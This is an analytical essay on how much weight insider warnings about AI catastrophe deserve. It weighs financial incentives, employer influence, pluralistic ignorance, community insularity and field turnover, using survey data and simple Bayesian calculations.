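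When an insider gives a warning, other researchers mostly learn what the insider thinks, which they may already know. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 5%. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the head of alignment science at Anthropic would give a figure like Hubinger's if AI is heading for catastrophe, and an 80% chance that he would give it if AI is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so her estimate rises only to 5.6%. A member of the public who had assumed that AI companies consider their products safe should raise their estimate much more.

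A warning deserves more weight if it rests on evidence that others can't see. Axios argues that it would be reckless to ignore people who work with unreleased models. That is a fair point about Coxon's remarks on monitoring, but it applies less to Hubinger's main reason for concern, that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, because researchers elsewhere can judge that claim for themselves.

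Insider warnings made it easier to speak up, at least for a few weeks. Of the six people in the table of September's statements, only Engels explicitly said he had changed his estimate. Coxon described expectations that were not met, and the other four stated a belief without saying it was new. Six people who chose to speak can't represent the field, but their statements give no reason to think that researchers' average p(doom) jumped in September 2026.

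No comparable before-and-after survey of researchers has been found for 2026. The Cybernews poll asked 103 researchers about self-improving AI in October, after all these events, but there is no earlier poll to compare it with. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If the Institute asks the same people the same question again, it can find out whether their estimates changed over the summer and autumn of 2026. To separate the effects of the attack, the resignations and the new models, it would also have to ask the panellists which of these had changed their estimates.

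## Money, employers and peers as explanations of what researchers believe and say

Most of the researchers who spoke out in September 2026 described beliefs they seem to have held for some time, so a change of belief can't fully explain why they spoke then. Money, employers and colleagues affect what people are willing to say, and may affect what they believe. People on both sides of the argument use these influences to explain away the other side's views. Each explanation implies a prediction that we can check, at least roughly.

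| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Researchers play down the risk to protect their jobs and funding | People whose income depends on AI sound less worried than those whose income doesn't |
| Researchers play up the risk to advertise their products | Warnings come mostly from people with something to sell, and stop when they leave |
| Researchers keep quiet because they misjudge their colleagues | People underestimate how many colleagues share their worry, and public statements come in bursts |
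| Researchers learn to worry from a close-knit community | Worried people rely on the same few sources, and outsiders seldom reach the same view |
| Newcomers replace sceptics | The field's average view changes slowly, while individuals keep their opinions |

### Who gains from which claim

Financial interest could push researchers in either direction, so it explains nothing until we say who gains from which claim.

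*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) records the argument that researchers should play down the risk because talking about it may lose them funding and attract regulation, and could lead to another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest decline. This shows that some people have argued for silence, but not how many researchers follow the advice. Self-interest can also influence what researchers believe without dishonesty. Bengio, for example, has said that wanting his work to be good made reassuring arguments easier to accept.

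The opposite suspicion is that when a company calls its product dangerous, it is also advertising how powerful the product is. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that talk of existential risk might be, "at least in part", a marketing strategy for some people.

If that were the main motive, warnings should get stronger as a company has more to sell. Sam Altman's became milder for years. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. This looks more like playing down the risk than advertising it, though he may have changed his mind. Fear of AI may also have been more useful to him in 2015, when he needed to attract donors and researchers to a new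 non-profit.

Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The warning is weak evidence of what the company believes, because lawyers list nearly every risk in case investors sue over one that the company failed to disclose. In *AI #192*, thezvi comments that the company's message to investors differs from the rest of its rhetoric, which suggests that the audience affects at least the tone.

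### People who left and people who stayed

Someone who gives up a lot of money to issue a warning probably means it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. (OpenAI later let him keep it.) Since he expected to own no part of the company, he can't have been advertising its products for profit.

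His decision is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Resignations are also easy to misread. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists Alex Turner among researchers who quit, but he left Google DeepMind after it permitted "killer drones". Two years earlier he had publicly rejected many of the standard arguments for existential risk, so counting his departure as a sign of growing fear of extinction would misrepresent his views.

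People who agree about the danger also make different choices. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, points out that Coxon left Anthropic while Hubinger, who shares his concern, stayed. Critics sometimes argue that the people who stay can't really believe what they say.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, he says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk, and that the companies won't stop building these systems just because he goes. His claim that staying helps deserves some suspicion because it is convenient for someone with a well-paid job. That suspicion applies much less to his estimate of the risk, since someone who wanted an excuse to stay would find it easier to say 1%.

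Down To Earth gives three reasons why worried people keep building AI. They think the benefits outweigh the risks, that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, or that somebody less responsible will get there first. None of these requires a low p(doom). In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a journalist who has spent time among AI staff describes meeting a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved a future more than people do. She doesn't think this view is common, but someone who held it could keep building AI while expecting humanity to end.

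### What the Palisade interviews can show

Nanda said this in a series of interviews that Palisade Research published in September 2026. Palisade recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 of them by the end of the month. It acknowledges that the sample isn't representative.

Palisade Research is also not neutral about the opinions it collects. It describes its mission as helping people avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents", and Smartmania reports that Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon. The only person in the published series who had worked at Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, who now runs Palisade. He says he left the company because AI development needs real government oversight.

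The interviewees insist that their concern is sincere and not marketing, but people who were marketing would say the same. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers that they should absolutely distrust her because the laboratory pays her.

Their description of the workplace is more informative. They say AI companies celebrate the employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. If so, a company and its employees can have opposite interests, and anyone who explains a warning by money has to specify whose money they mean. The company might gain from a reputation for frighteningly powerful products, while an engineer who keeps warning about them loses standing with her manager.

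The interviews can't show whether people become more candid after they leave their employers. Geoffrey Irving, who has left both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, well above the minimum that Nanda gives. The difference could mean that current staff play the risk down, or that the most worried people are the most likely to leave. A better test would be to ask the same people for their p(doom) while they are employed and again a year after they leave, with a promise of anonymity both times.

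### Company researchers and academics compared

If employers shape opinions, researchers in companies should answer surveys differently from those in universities. A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in the summer of 2024 found a few such differences. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. Both results are consistent with people playing down problems that might hurt their employer.

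Hype was the main worry of 7% of company researchers, compared with 4% of university researchers, which is odd if company researchers are trying to make AI sound more powerful than it is. O'Donovan and colleagues report no difference between the sectors in the share who named existential risk, but so few people named it that the survey could easily have missed a real difference, such as 3% in one sector and 4% in the other.

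Researchers' views of the technology mattered more than where they worked. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry of 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of language-processing researchers, supports the same conclusion. It found that 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. People seem to judge their own employers kindly. But working in industry hardly predicted whether respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The paper lists the ten strongest correlations between respondents' backgrounds and their opinions, and the weakest is 0.19. The correlation between industry employment and the catastrophe question isn't on the list, so it can't be much stronger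 than 0.19, which would account for less than 4% of the variation in the answers.

Even a large gap between the views of company and academic researchers wouldn't prove that salaries change beliefs. People who think AI is safe may be more willing to work for an AI company, and company staff can see unreleased models that academics can't. These factors may explain why company researchers seemed slightly less worried than academics in Field's survey but more inclined to expect explosive progress in the 2025 interviews about automating AI research.

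### What researchers think their colleagues think

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people in a group privately hold a view but each thinks the others don't. Someone who thinks she is the only one worried keeps quiet, and her silence leads her worried colleagues to think they are alone too.

Michael and colleagues looked for mistakes like this in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022 they surveyed 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Respondents said whether they agreed with a statement, then guessed which of five ranges contained the share of their colleagues who would agree.

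| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Researchers should draw more on related sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

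In the survey, researchers misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling. They thought nearly half believed existing methods would be enough, but only about one in six did.

Of the respondents, 58% agreed that understanding the potential benefits and risks of AGI should be a significant priority, and respondents expected a similar split. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers in the field know the subject is controversial, which seems to count against the idea that they were silent because they misjudged each other's views.

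However, all the average guesses in the table lie between 47% and 65%, and people who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle. Someone who answered 50% every time would have been off by 33 points on scaling but by only eight on AGI, so the accurate guess about AGI may be luck. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were wrong by 20.9 points on average, a little more than those who were slightly confident.

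In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents said the comparison to nuclear war was too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. A researcher who privately worried about AI at the time therefore shared that worry with many colleagues, though most disagreed with her.

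Nobody seems to have repeated these paired questions since then, so the later evidence comes from when people speak up. Suppose five researchers at a company are all privately worried. One will speak up alone, another will speak once one colleague has, the next once two have, and so on, so all five end up speaking. But if the person who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, only the first speaks, even though all five believe the same things as before. The economist Timur Kuran used this kind of model to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise.

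thezvi, in *AI #189*, calls the statements of autumn 2026 a "Preference Cascade", which is Kuran's process under another name. The open letter that AI company employees signed in July could have helped to start it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counts about 1,337 signatures, and adding one name to a list that long is much safer than posting alone.

At least one insider doesn't fit this explanation. Hours before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself if things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He was describing a new doubt rather than an old belief, and he didn't wait for the others. David Duvenaud, a Toronto computer scientist who has worked at Anthropic, also disputes that insiders have been hiding their views. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee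 that laboratory staff openly discuss on Twitter the lack of a plan for AI's effects on the economy and democracy, and that this is "not a secret insider opinion", according to openparliament.ca. People may find that easier to discuss than extinction, though.

### A close-knit community

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people who worry about existential risk from AI belong to a community that produces its own members and evidence. They look at online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people who share the concern, enter an essay competition, and then take a research job funded by the same donors. She would also learn to assign probabilities to events that have never happened. Ahmed and colleagues think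 these activities reinforce one another and mix moral convictions with factual claims, and that members carry the resulting ideas into companies, universities and governments.

People inside the community accept part of this. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They mentioned insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical arguments when asked about the movement's mistakes. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a forum post about the same interviews, objected that most of the 17 worked for leading AI companies, Open Philanthropy, or its allies and grantees. The interviewer had looked for people with diverse opinions but still drew largely from one network.

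But the members of this network disagree widely. Seven of the 17 accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree and two explicitly rejected it, which was more opposition than the interviewer had expected. At the 2026 summit on existential risk, attendees' estimates ran from 5% to 95%. The range would be much narrower if they were simply repeating a number the community had given them. Hinton and Bengio also became worried after long careers outside the network, and in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the dangers gave the same median estimate as everyone else.

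The community's defenders say it is also less isolated than it used to be. One reader, replying to a Transformer article about the community's separate intellectual ecosystem, pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had held a conference for traditional academics and offered £15 million in grants, enough for only half the projects it wanted to fund. The reader added that most researchers on the MATS training programme publish at a major conference. This is a good answer to the complaint that outsiders never check the community's technical work, but a weaker one on p(doom), because conference reviewers judge whether an experiment supports a narrow claim and don't assess whether AI will kill everyone.

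Ahmed and colleagues also don't measure whether joining the community makes people more worried. Worried people may just be more likely to join. MATS could test this by asking all its applicants for their p(doom), then again a year later. If the estimates rose more among applicants it narrowly accepted than among those it narrowly rejected, membership would probably be the cause.

### Newcomers instead of converts

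The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea by comparing the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose eminent scientists survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while outsiders who had never worked with the scientist published over 8% more. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the scientists who died had controlled grants or journals, so outsiders seem to have been reluctant, rather than unable, to challenge them.

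AI doesn't fit this pattern well. Two of its most eminent scientists, Hinton and Bengio, became worried before most of their colleagues. Samuel Marks says senior employees at Anthropic tend to be more concerned than junior ones, the reverse of what Planck would have predicted.

A field can also renew itself without any funerals, if it grows quickly. Half of the respondents to the NLP survey had published their first research in the field in 2015 or later. If a field grows by 20% a year and 5% of its members leave each year, then after six years only about a quarter of its members were there at the start:

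(0.95 / 1.2)⁶ = 25%

Still, newcomers can't explain why AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence jumped from 2059 to 2047 between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Suppose that 30% of the respondents in 2023 were new to the field and that nobody else had changed their mind. If we treat the date as a simple average, the newcomers' date would have to be earlier than everyone else's by:

12 / 0.3 = 40 years

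That would be 2019, which had already passed, so many established researchers must have changed their minds. Turnover is a more plausible explanation for the small rise in concern about catastrophe. AI Impacts could check this by comparing respondents who entered the field at different times.

### When a cause discredits a belief

The influence of money, employers or peers is a reason to discount a researcher's view of AI risk only if it would have produced the same belief or statement whether or not the danger was real. Finding such an influence doesn't refute the view, because true beliefs have causes too.

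Financial interest can do this. Suppose a disinterested researcher has a 60% chance of issuing a warning if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose that half of all researchers would issue a warning in any case because it pays. The chance of hearing a warning from a randomly chosen researcher is then:

If catastrophe is coming: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%

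If it isn't: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%

The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3, so the warning is now only weak evidence of danger. Reassurance is likewise weaker evidence of safety when it comes from people who are paid to reassure. A speaker's incentives don't weaken arguments that readers can check for themselves, such as Hinton's point that identical digital models can pool what they learn.

Warnings from researchers in the same community need a different correction. Suppose ten researchers each issue a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2. A reader should multiply the odds of catastrophe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if the researchers reached their views independently, but only by 2 if nine of them are repeating what the tenth taught them. Real communities fall between these cases, because members learn from one another but also do their own research.

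Researchers' mistakes about what their colleagues believe mostly explain when they speak. A researcher who kept quiet about AI risk until 2026 because she thought no one shared her worry already had reasons for it, and those reasons are no better or worse now that she has spoken. People who found her silence reassuring may have been wrong to do so.

Turnover likewise explains when a field's average level of concern changes, but not whether the new average is closer to the truth. If the newcomers chose the field because they were already worried, their arrival would raise the average without anyone having learned anything about AI, which would be a reason to doubt the new average.
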